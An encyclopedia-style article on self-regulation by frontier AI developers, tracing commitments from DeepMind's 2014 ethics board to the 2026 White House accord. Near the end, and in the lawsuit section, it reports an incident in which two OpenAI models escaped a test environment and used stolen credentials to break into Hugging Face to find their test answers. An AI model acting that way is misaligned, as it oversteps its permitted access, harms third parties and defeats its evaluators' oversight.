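# Self-regulation and ethical commitments of frontier AI developers

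## What self-regulation means in AI development

Self-regulation in AI development means that the companies training AI models write rules for their own conduct, check whether they follow them and decide what happens if they do not. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. Since 2014 they have promised, among other things, to set up ethics boards, to stay out of weapons work, to test models for dangerous abilities and to stop development if the risks grow too great. California and the European Union have begun to legislate, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, treats the companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about whether such commitments change what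 companies do and whether they can substitute for law.

### Who writes, monitors and enforces the rule

A rule of conduct needs someone to write it, someone to check whether people follow it and someone to act when they do not. Under public regulation, the state does all three. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, reviews medical devices before they go on sale and can later recall them or withdraw their authorisation. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them.

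American debates about AI usually take their example of co-regulation from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds, oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, but would later have to do so before releasing them in the United States. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed a narrower proposal with the SEC. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), its AI safety standards would have companies undergo a yearly independent examination and report publicly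 on their AI safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who monitors | Who enforces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | The company, sometimes with an auditor it hires | Its managers or board | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Industry-wide scheme | A group of companies | A body the group sets up | The same body | US age ratings for video games |
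| Co-regulation | An industry body, under public supervision | The industry body | The industry body and a public authority | FINRA |
| Public regulation | A legislature or agency | An agency | The agency and the courts | FDA rules on medical devices |

Real schemes often fall between these rows. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes in consumer markets, places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation. It also reproduces a scale of state involvement from the scholars Bartle and Vass. At one end, firms and a regulator jointly operate rules based on a statute. "Facilitated self-regulation", in which the state openly supports a scheme without backing it by statute, is near the other end.

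The accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 fits this last description. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four points: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The accord creates no new legal requirement, even though the president signed it, and according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). If that group gained the power to approve audits or punish breaches,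 the accord would become co-regulation.

European institutions have distinguished self-regulation from co-regulation more strictly. *European parliament council commission interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (Voermans, 2003) reproduces their 2003 agreement, which has since been replaced. Under that agreement, co-regulation required a legislative act that set the objectives and entrusted recognised parties with reaching them. Self-regulation covered guidelines that companies or associations adopted "amongst themselves and for themselves". The agreement excluded both wherever fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake.

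Much of the older literature is about industries, while the most detailed rules in AI come from single companies. The OECD reserves "industry self-regulation" for groups of firms. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also recognises self-regulation by a single firm, and calls it unilateral. A company acting alone can quickly adopt a strict policy or loosen it. An industry scheme can hold rivals to the same standard, but they have to agree on it first, and the OECD warns that organisers may weaken the rules to win support. If the scheme keeps regulation away, companies that stay outside also benefit without contributing to it. Getting firms to join is therefore a separate problem from getting members to comply, as the UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* notes of voluntary schemes in general.

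Letting officials examine a model before release is a different practice. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which developers may give the US government limited early access to their models. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes such review, which is an exchange of information, from accountability, which usually requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to judge conduct against stated commitments. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the distinction. The distinction is still sound, because an official who sees a model early but has no standard to apply to it gains information without regulating anything.

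### Five kinds of voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law requires and no court is expected to enforce. Governments can still prompt such promises. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents that year's promises as steps for companies to take while the administration worked on regulation. Public statements can also carry legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against firms such as DoNotPay for unsubstantiated claims about their AI. Those cases concerned marketing claims, though, and a pledge about future safety work is harder to judge by the same standard.

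The promises of AI companies fall into five kinds:

- A statement of values announces aims. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to AI that benefits all of humanity.
- A ban on certain uses rules out a kind of work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons.
- A conditional promise takes effect if something happens. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards.
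- A promise about process concerns testing, reporting or similar routines. Fifteen companies promised in 2023 to test models internally and externally before release, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
- A structural promise concerns who controls the company. OpenAI said in 2019 that its non-profit board would govern its new commercial arm.

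Anthropic has made a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its risks pass a stated level and safeguards are lacking. Companies usually make such pledges in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it.

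The five kinds differ in how easily an outsider can notice a breach. A company rarely does anything that plainly contradicts a statement of values. A ban is clearer, but its scope can be disputed, for example over whether software for military logistics counts as weapons work. With conditional promises, the company itself normally decides whether the condition has been met. Testing leaves records, but these help outsiders only if they are allowed to read them. Structural promises are the easiest to inspect on paper because control over a company rests on legal documents, although a board with formal power may never use it.

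### What makes a promise checkable, and what makes it credible

Outsiders can check a promise when it names a specific act, sets a deadline and commits the company to publishing evidence. An invented promise in the general style of the 2026 accord might read, "We will maintain robust internal controls and have an independent auditor assess them." It sets no deadline for the audit, so outsiders could never point to a date by which the company had broken it. It also leaves the scope of the audit open and allows the auditor to report only to the board.

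A checkable version would read: "By 30 June 2027, and every year after, an audit firm that sells us no other services will test whether our staff can detect and stop a model that gets out of its test environment. We will publish the firm's criteria before the test and its full findings within 30 days of receiving them." By August 2027 any reader could tell whether the company had done this. But the new wording covers only one danger, whereas "robust internal controls" seems to cover all of them, and a company could keep the precise promise while neglecting everything outside it.

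Checking shows whether a company kept its word. It gives the company no reason to do so. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. A little arithmetic shows how the two properties connect. Let *K* be the cost of keeping the promise, *L* the loss the company suffers if someone catches it in a breach, and *p* the probability of getting caught. For a company that weighs only its own costs, the promise is credible when

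*p* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a safety promise means a delay that costs a developer $100 million, while being caught breaking it would cost $300 million in fines and lost customers. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of noticing a breach, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $60 million, which is less than the cost of keeping it. If public audits raise that chance to one in two, the expected loss rises to $150 million, and keeping the promise becomes the better choice financially. Evidence makes detection more likely, and sanctions increase the loss if a breach is detected. Competition mainly raises the cost of keeping the promise, since a month's delay costs more when a rival is a month behind, so a promise can lose credibility even if its wording stays the same.

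In a case described by the OECD, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule in 2010 against unexpectedly high mobile phone bills. The industry's association updated its own code in 2011 to give customers free alerts about usage and international roaming. The commission put its rule on hold, reserved the right to act if companies did not comply, and tracked their compliance on a public website. Customers could see whether the alerts arrived, and companies knew that failing to send them could bring regulation.

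Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding" and told reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That sanction depends on an accident, so a company that skips its audit and has no accident faces no penalty.

### Three senses of responsibility

Arguments about what AI companies owe the public often depend on what "responsible" means. The word has at least three senses. Calling a company responsible for an effect can mean that it caused the effect, that it had a duty to prevent it, or that it is answerable afterwards to someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

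A 2026 lawsuit illustrates the difference between causation, duty and answerability. After a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a legal group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI. Duball reports that the plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer-fraud law and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse OpenAI. Whether an autonomous system's act counts as its developer's act is partly a question of causation. OpenAI may also have had a duty to test more safely, even if nobody at the company intended or directed the breach. The court can make OpenAI answer for its conduct by calling for evidence and ordering a remedy.

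Rost takes a fuller account of answerability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who sets three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can require a justification, and that body can impose consequences. A company that publishes a frank report on its own failures meets the first condition but may meet neither of the others.

Responsibility can mean causing a harm, having a duty to prevent it, or having to answer for it, and a developer can accept one kind while rejecting another. If a stranger commits fraud with a freely downloadable model, the model's developer is among the causes. Whether the developer had a duty to prevent the fraud depends on what it could have foreseen and done. In many places, it will not have to answer to anyone, whether or not it had that duty. Official language tends to blur these distinctions. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*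 (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement, refers to a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions". This describes a duty, but sharing it among states and companies leaves open who must answer when protection fails.

### The frontier developers in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer the most capable public models. Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also develop frontier models, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips the industry uses for training. These six signed the 2026 accord. All but xAI had also joined the 2023 White House commitments, whose fifteen signatories included Amazon and Microsoft. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models are some months behind the leaders, joined neither. According to the OECD, self-regulation is easier to manage when there are few firms, but low participation weakens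 it. A scheme limited to American companies has this weakness.

### Main commitments, 2014 to 2026

- January 2014: DeepMind obtains Google's agreement to an ethics board as part of its sale.
- December 2015: OpenAI starts as a non-profit with the stated aim of benefiting humanity.
- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI.
- January 2017: Researchers and company leaders endorse the Asilomar AI Principles.
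- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI Principles.
- March 2019: OpenAI places a new profit-capped company under its non-profit board.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI form the Frontier Model Forum.
- September 2023: Eight more companies join the White House commitments.
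- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord.

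## The early ethical commitments and what became of them

Between 2014 and 2019, AI companies made their early promises with little pressure from governments. Founders asked for some of these promises because they worried about who would control a very powerful technology. Employees won others by objecting to a particular contract. Enough years have passed to compare the wording of each promise with what the company later did.

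### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. As part of the purchase, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology. The public learned of the board only through a leak to a technology news site. According to The Guardian, senior people at DeepMind later confirmed the board existed and cited it as proof that the company was leading on ethics, but would not name its members, describe its discussions or confirm that it had ever officially met. Later press accounts describe a single meeting in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

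Only the two parties to the sale could have enforced this agreement, and they have not published it. The agreement may have covered more than the board. Transformer, an AI news outlet, quotes an early assurance that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, treats a limit of this kind as a condition of the sale and Google's later contract with the Pentagon as a betrayal of it. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the contract breached the terms of the sale, but the assurance is clear, and it no longer holds for the models DeepMind builds.

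DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get something stronger, such as a legal structure like that of a non-profit, because they believed no single corporation should control the AI they were researching. The talks ended in April 2021, when DeepMind told its staff that Google had refused, according to TechYes, which cited a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. Two years after the refusal, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and assigned the combined unit to build its commercial Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led that unit, stepped aside in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that this came after "a groundswell of pushback" from employees and the loss of several senior researchers.

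### The Partnership on AI and the Asilomar principles

Five large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice and explain the technology to the public. It soon admitted universities and campaign groups. Members accept a short set of tenets, one of which opposes AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The Partnership cannot inspect members' work or fine them, so its heaviest penalty is expulsion.

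Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. The Partnership has continued, and in 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models safely. It has lasted partly because it asks companies to take part in discussions without asking them to give anything up.

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised it and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among those who endorsed the final list of 23. One principle describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with a responsibility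 to shape those implications. This goes further than the common view that only the user is responsible for misuse, but it does not make designers accountable to any named person or body.

Another principle is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The industry had no agreed safety standards in 2017, so nobody could have measured whether a developer was falling short of them. Four of the leading developers started cooperating on safety through the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, while also racing to release products. People could cite the forum as compliance or the release schedules as a breach, and the principle includes no test for deciding between them. California's legislature endorsed the whole list in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force.

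### Google's AI Principles

Google wrote its principles in response to employee protests over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published seven objectives for its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue.

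Google ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law or human rights. It allowed itself to pursue other technologies likely to cause overall harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but only Google judged whether it had met them.

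The ban was narrower than many people remembered. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" also left room for argument. One could say that the purpose of a program that sorts drone footage is analysis, even if an officer uses the results to pick a target. While the ban was in force, Google took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. The company uses the contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

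In March 2019 Google added an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight members and four meetings planned for the year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Because the council had no power to see or stop a project, it looked to some critics like ethics washing, the use of ethical language or bodies to gain trust without changing conduct. This criticism was never tested because the council never met.

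Google kept its list of excluded uses until 4 February 2025, when Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They justified the change by saying that AI had turned from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was now a global competition for leadership in which "democracies should lead". According to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), the new principles replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

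Critics objected both to the change and to how Google made it. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the deleted promises, a spokesperson pointed to the blog post, which did not mention them. In a letter, the Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the replacement language vague. The TechCentral column *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) accused Hassabis of presenting the decision as inevitable progress.

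Google still promises to respect international law and to weigh benefits against risks, so Hassabis was partly right when he said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". But dropping the list of exclusions did change them. The list ruled out certain work whatever its benefits, while a weighing test allows that work whenever the company judges the benefits large enough.

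### Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon

The practical effect became visible on 27 April 2026, when Google signed a deal for classified military work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 600 employees had urged Pichai that day to refuse such work. The Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers interviewed for Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government wants.

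A Google spokesperson called the sale of access to its commercial models "a responsible approach to supporting national security", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. But in February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google thus seems to distinguish general-purpose tools from custom weapons. Outsiders now have to infer this distinction from individual decisions, though the company published it on its website before 2025.

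In practice, employees had enforced the 2018 principles, and by 2026 they had lost much of their power. Layoffs had made resignation a weaker threat. A former engineer who had quit over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Some staff left anyway. Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October 2026 and told Biddle she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people.

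### The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

In July 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Musk signed a pledge on autonomous weapons organised by the Future of Life Institute. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the announcement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). The signatories promised that they would "neither participate in nor support" efforts to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and called for national and international laws on them. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* presents the promise as a stopgap until such laws exist. It set up no body to hear complaints, so each signatory decides whether it has complied.

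Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon contract, thinks the contract put the pledge's signatories in breach of it. Writing as turntrout in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he said that the honest courses for them were to explain themselves, renounce the pledge, or quit. One prominent signatory, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, did leave in August 2026. Turner welcomed his departure in an update to the longer version of the essay (2026), but acknowledged that no public information connected it to the contract. Dean spoke of having more freedom to pursue scientific discovery, according to Axios. Musk has the same difficulty as Hassabis, because his company xAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

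Whether this breaches the pledge depends on what "support" means. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on a drone, and there is no public evidence that Gemini controls any weapon. The signatories have kept their word if "support" means building a weapon, but not if it includes supplying a general tool to an armed force and giving up the right to refuse a use. The broader reading fits the text better, because the pledge lists development and manufacture separately from support for them.

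### How other developers dropped their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade customers to use its models for "military and warfare" purposes. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as securing open-source software with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. By December it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones.

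Meta's licence for its freely downloadable Llama models also barred military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, arguing that US security would benefit if American open models became the standard. The ban had been hard to enforce. Researchers linked to China's army had already adapted a Llama model without permission. Anthropic never had such a broad ban, but in June 2024 it made exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence.

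These were rules for customers, which a company can rewrite overnight. Few people had treated them as promises to the public until they disappeared. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had announced agreements on classified networks with eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Anthropic had refused the "any lawful purpose" terms, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

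OpenAI's own agreement with the Department of War, signed in February 2026, led to a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Days after signing, the company added language that bars domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from commercial brokers, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). This closed a gap, because American law lets agencies buy such data without a warrant. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken the assurance.

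On 8 July, OpenAI published a general policy, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Under it, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law and its oversight. The policy allows some work on targeting, subject to heightened scrutiny, and does not exclude offensive operations. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI, and that democracies should not go without tools that their adversaries have. Critics of the Pentagon contracts doubt the first argument, because the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons is limited, and deferring to it leaves the hard cases to whichever agency holds the contract. The policy is still more precise than the ban it replaced. OpenAI has defined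 domestic mass surveillance in writing and said what it means by appropriate human judgement, so a court or a journalist could check the facts against those definitions.

### OpenAI's Charter and the release of GPT-2

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, made an unusual promise to its competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

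The promise is less precise than its two-year figure suggests, because someone must estimate a rival's chance of success from outside and decide whether the rival shares OpenAI's values. The Charter leaves both judgements to OpenAI. It also refers to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but humanity cannot enforce that duty in court, so in practice the only possible enforcer was OpenAI's own board.

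OpenAI still cited the clause years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, omits the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The nearest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old clause because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but it specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

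Altman's general reason for revising the principles is that the future is unpredictable and OpenAI must be ready to change its positions. He said he would be open about "when, how, and why" they change, but did not explain why the Charter's promise was missing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes the document as a defence of decisions the company had already taken for business reasons. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website after the rewrite, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's view of competition has shifted. In November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power, while also proposing shared safety standards.

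OpenAI's early restraint in publishing had a clearer outcome. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, partner universities studied possible misuse. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

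Some researchers dismissed the delay as publicity, and others complained that it kept them from checking OpenAI's results. In August 2019, two graduate students built and released a model of the same size, which showed how short-lived such restraint could be. Altman now calls the fear "a misplaced worry" that led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing systems in steps and learning from their use. The absence of harm does not show that the delay prevented anything, or that the caution was unreasonable in February 2019, when nobody knew how people would use such a model.

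GPT-2 was an easy test of OpenAI's restraint, because the company had no product to sell and lost little by waiting. With GPT-3 in 2020, it again withheld the model but sold access to it. From then on, secrecy served both the company's commercial interests and its stated concern for safety, and outsiders could no longer tell which motivated its decisions to withhold models.

### Who controls OpenAI

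OpenAI began as a non-profit so that no shareholder could push it towards profit. It added a commercial arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It put the new company under the non-profit's board and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. OpenAI later said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

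The board used its power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the non-profit would no longer control. It said that it now needed larger investments, and that investors putting in that much money wanted conventional shares. Former employees and charity lawyers objected that the change would hand assets meant for the public to private owners. Musk, a co-founder, had already sued OpenAI.

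The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over the restructuring because they supervise charities in their states. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October. After investigating for a year and a half, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that he had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and make safety a priority. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns, which Altman said had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but made less sense with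 several.

The Foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%. *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* (2026), from the Fletcher School, concludes that the non-profit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That confuses ownership with control, since a body that appoints all of a company's directors can steer it with a minority of the shares. The overlap between the two boards is a stronger objection. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, counts only two Foundation directors out of eleven who do not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement with California. The other nine are supposed to hold the company to its mission while also serving as its directors.

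OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings, and the 2024 version no longer mentions safety, according to the year-by-year comparison in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of the word "safely" with the restructuring. The omission is weaker evidence of the company's priorities than it looks, because the new sentence closely follows the mission statement in the 2018 Charter, which did not contain the word either. The dissolution of several safety teams, which the *OpenAI Report Card* also lists, is stronger evidence. However, OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 and cited AI safety as the reason, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026).

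### Which commitments lasted

| Commitment | Kind | Who could enforce it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board, 2014 | Structural | Google and DeepMind | Lapsed without an announcement |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Process | Its members | Lasted |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Values | Nobody | Unchanged, with no test of compliance |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, 2018 | Conditional | OpenAI's board | Never invoked, absent from the 2026 principles |
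| Google's excluded uses, 2018 | Ban | Google, under pressure from staff | Deleted in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Ban | Each signatory | Still in place, compliance in dispute |
| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | Process | OpenAI | Completed in nine months |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Process | Google | Dissolved before it met |
| Non-profit control of OpenAI, 2019 | Structural | The board and two attorneys general | Kept in altered form, without the profit cap |

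Statements of values lasted best, mainly because companies gave up nothing by keeping them. Bans on military use did badly. They were clear enough for employees and journalists to notice when a company's work conflicted with them, and when a large customer appeared, Google, OpenAI and Meta each changed the rule instead of breaking it openly. A count of broken promises would miss these changes and make the record look better than it is.

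The structural promises turned out very differently. DeepMind's founders relied on a private agreement with the company that had bought them, which nobody else had standing to enforce. OpenAI had made its promise by organizing as a charity, so two public officials could demand changes to its plans before it restructured. The officials did not preserve everything in the original arrangement, but they are the only outsiders who made a company retreat from a plan to abandon one of these commitments.

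OpenAI's promise to assist a rival remains untested. The company has never publicly identified a project that met the conditions, although several rivals now build models about as capable as its own and at least one, Anthropic, was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety. OpenAI has never said whether it thinks no rival is close enough to AGI or considers none of them sufficiently aligned with its values.

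## The case that developers should bind themselves first

Several of the people behind those early promises have argued that developers must answer for the effects of their systems and should restrain themselves before the law requires it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis told Time in 2023 that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things with a technology this powerful. He compared some AI researchers to experimentalists who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

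Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written the fullest case for developers binding themselves first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it.

Taken together, the leaders' essays and interviews rest on four premises:

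1. Developers learn what their systems can do, and how they fail, before anyone else does.
2. Legislatures write rules too slowly for a technology that changes within months.
3. When a leading company adopts a good practice, its rivals tend to follow.
4. Others will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to careless ones.

Any company that already builds frontier models has reason to take precautions now, because it learns about its models before outsiders do and the law is slow to respond. Only the claims about rivals are relevant to whether someone worried about frontier models should build them at all.

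In a May 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that they expected the world to need an international agency for the most powerful systems. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what such an agency might later require, and that countries could then put those measures into law.

### What developers know

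A developer watches a model during training and can run tests that nobody outside can repeat. Even with this advantage, OpenAI was slow to recognize an intrusion by its own models in July 2026. Two of them broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

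Developers also decide how much of their knowledge to share. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as Amodei's most important admission. Amodei's remedy is to embed outside evaluators who have an employee's access, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents. At Anthropic, each evaluator is to have a badge, a desk and a laptop from the company, and may publish the findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

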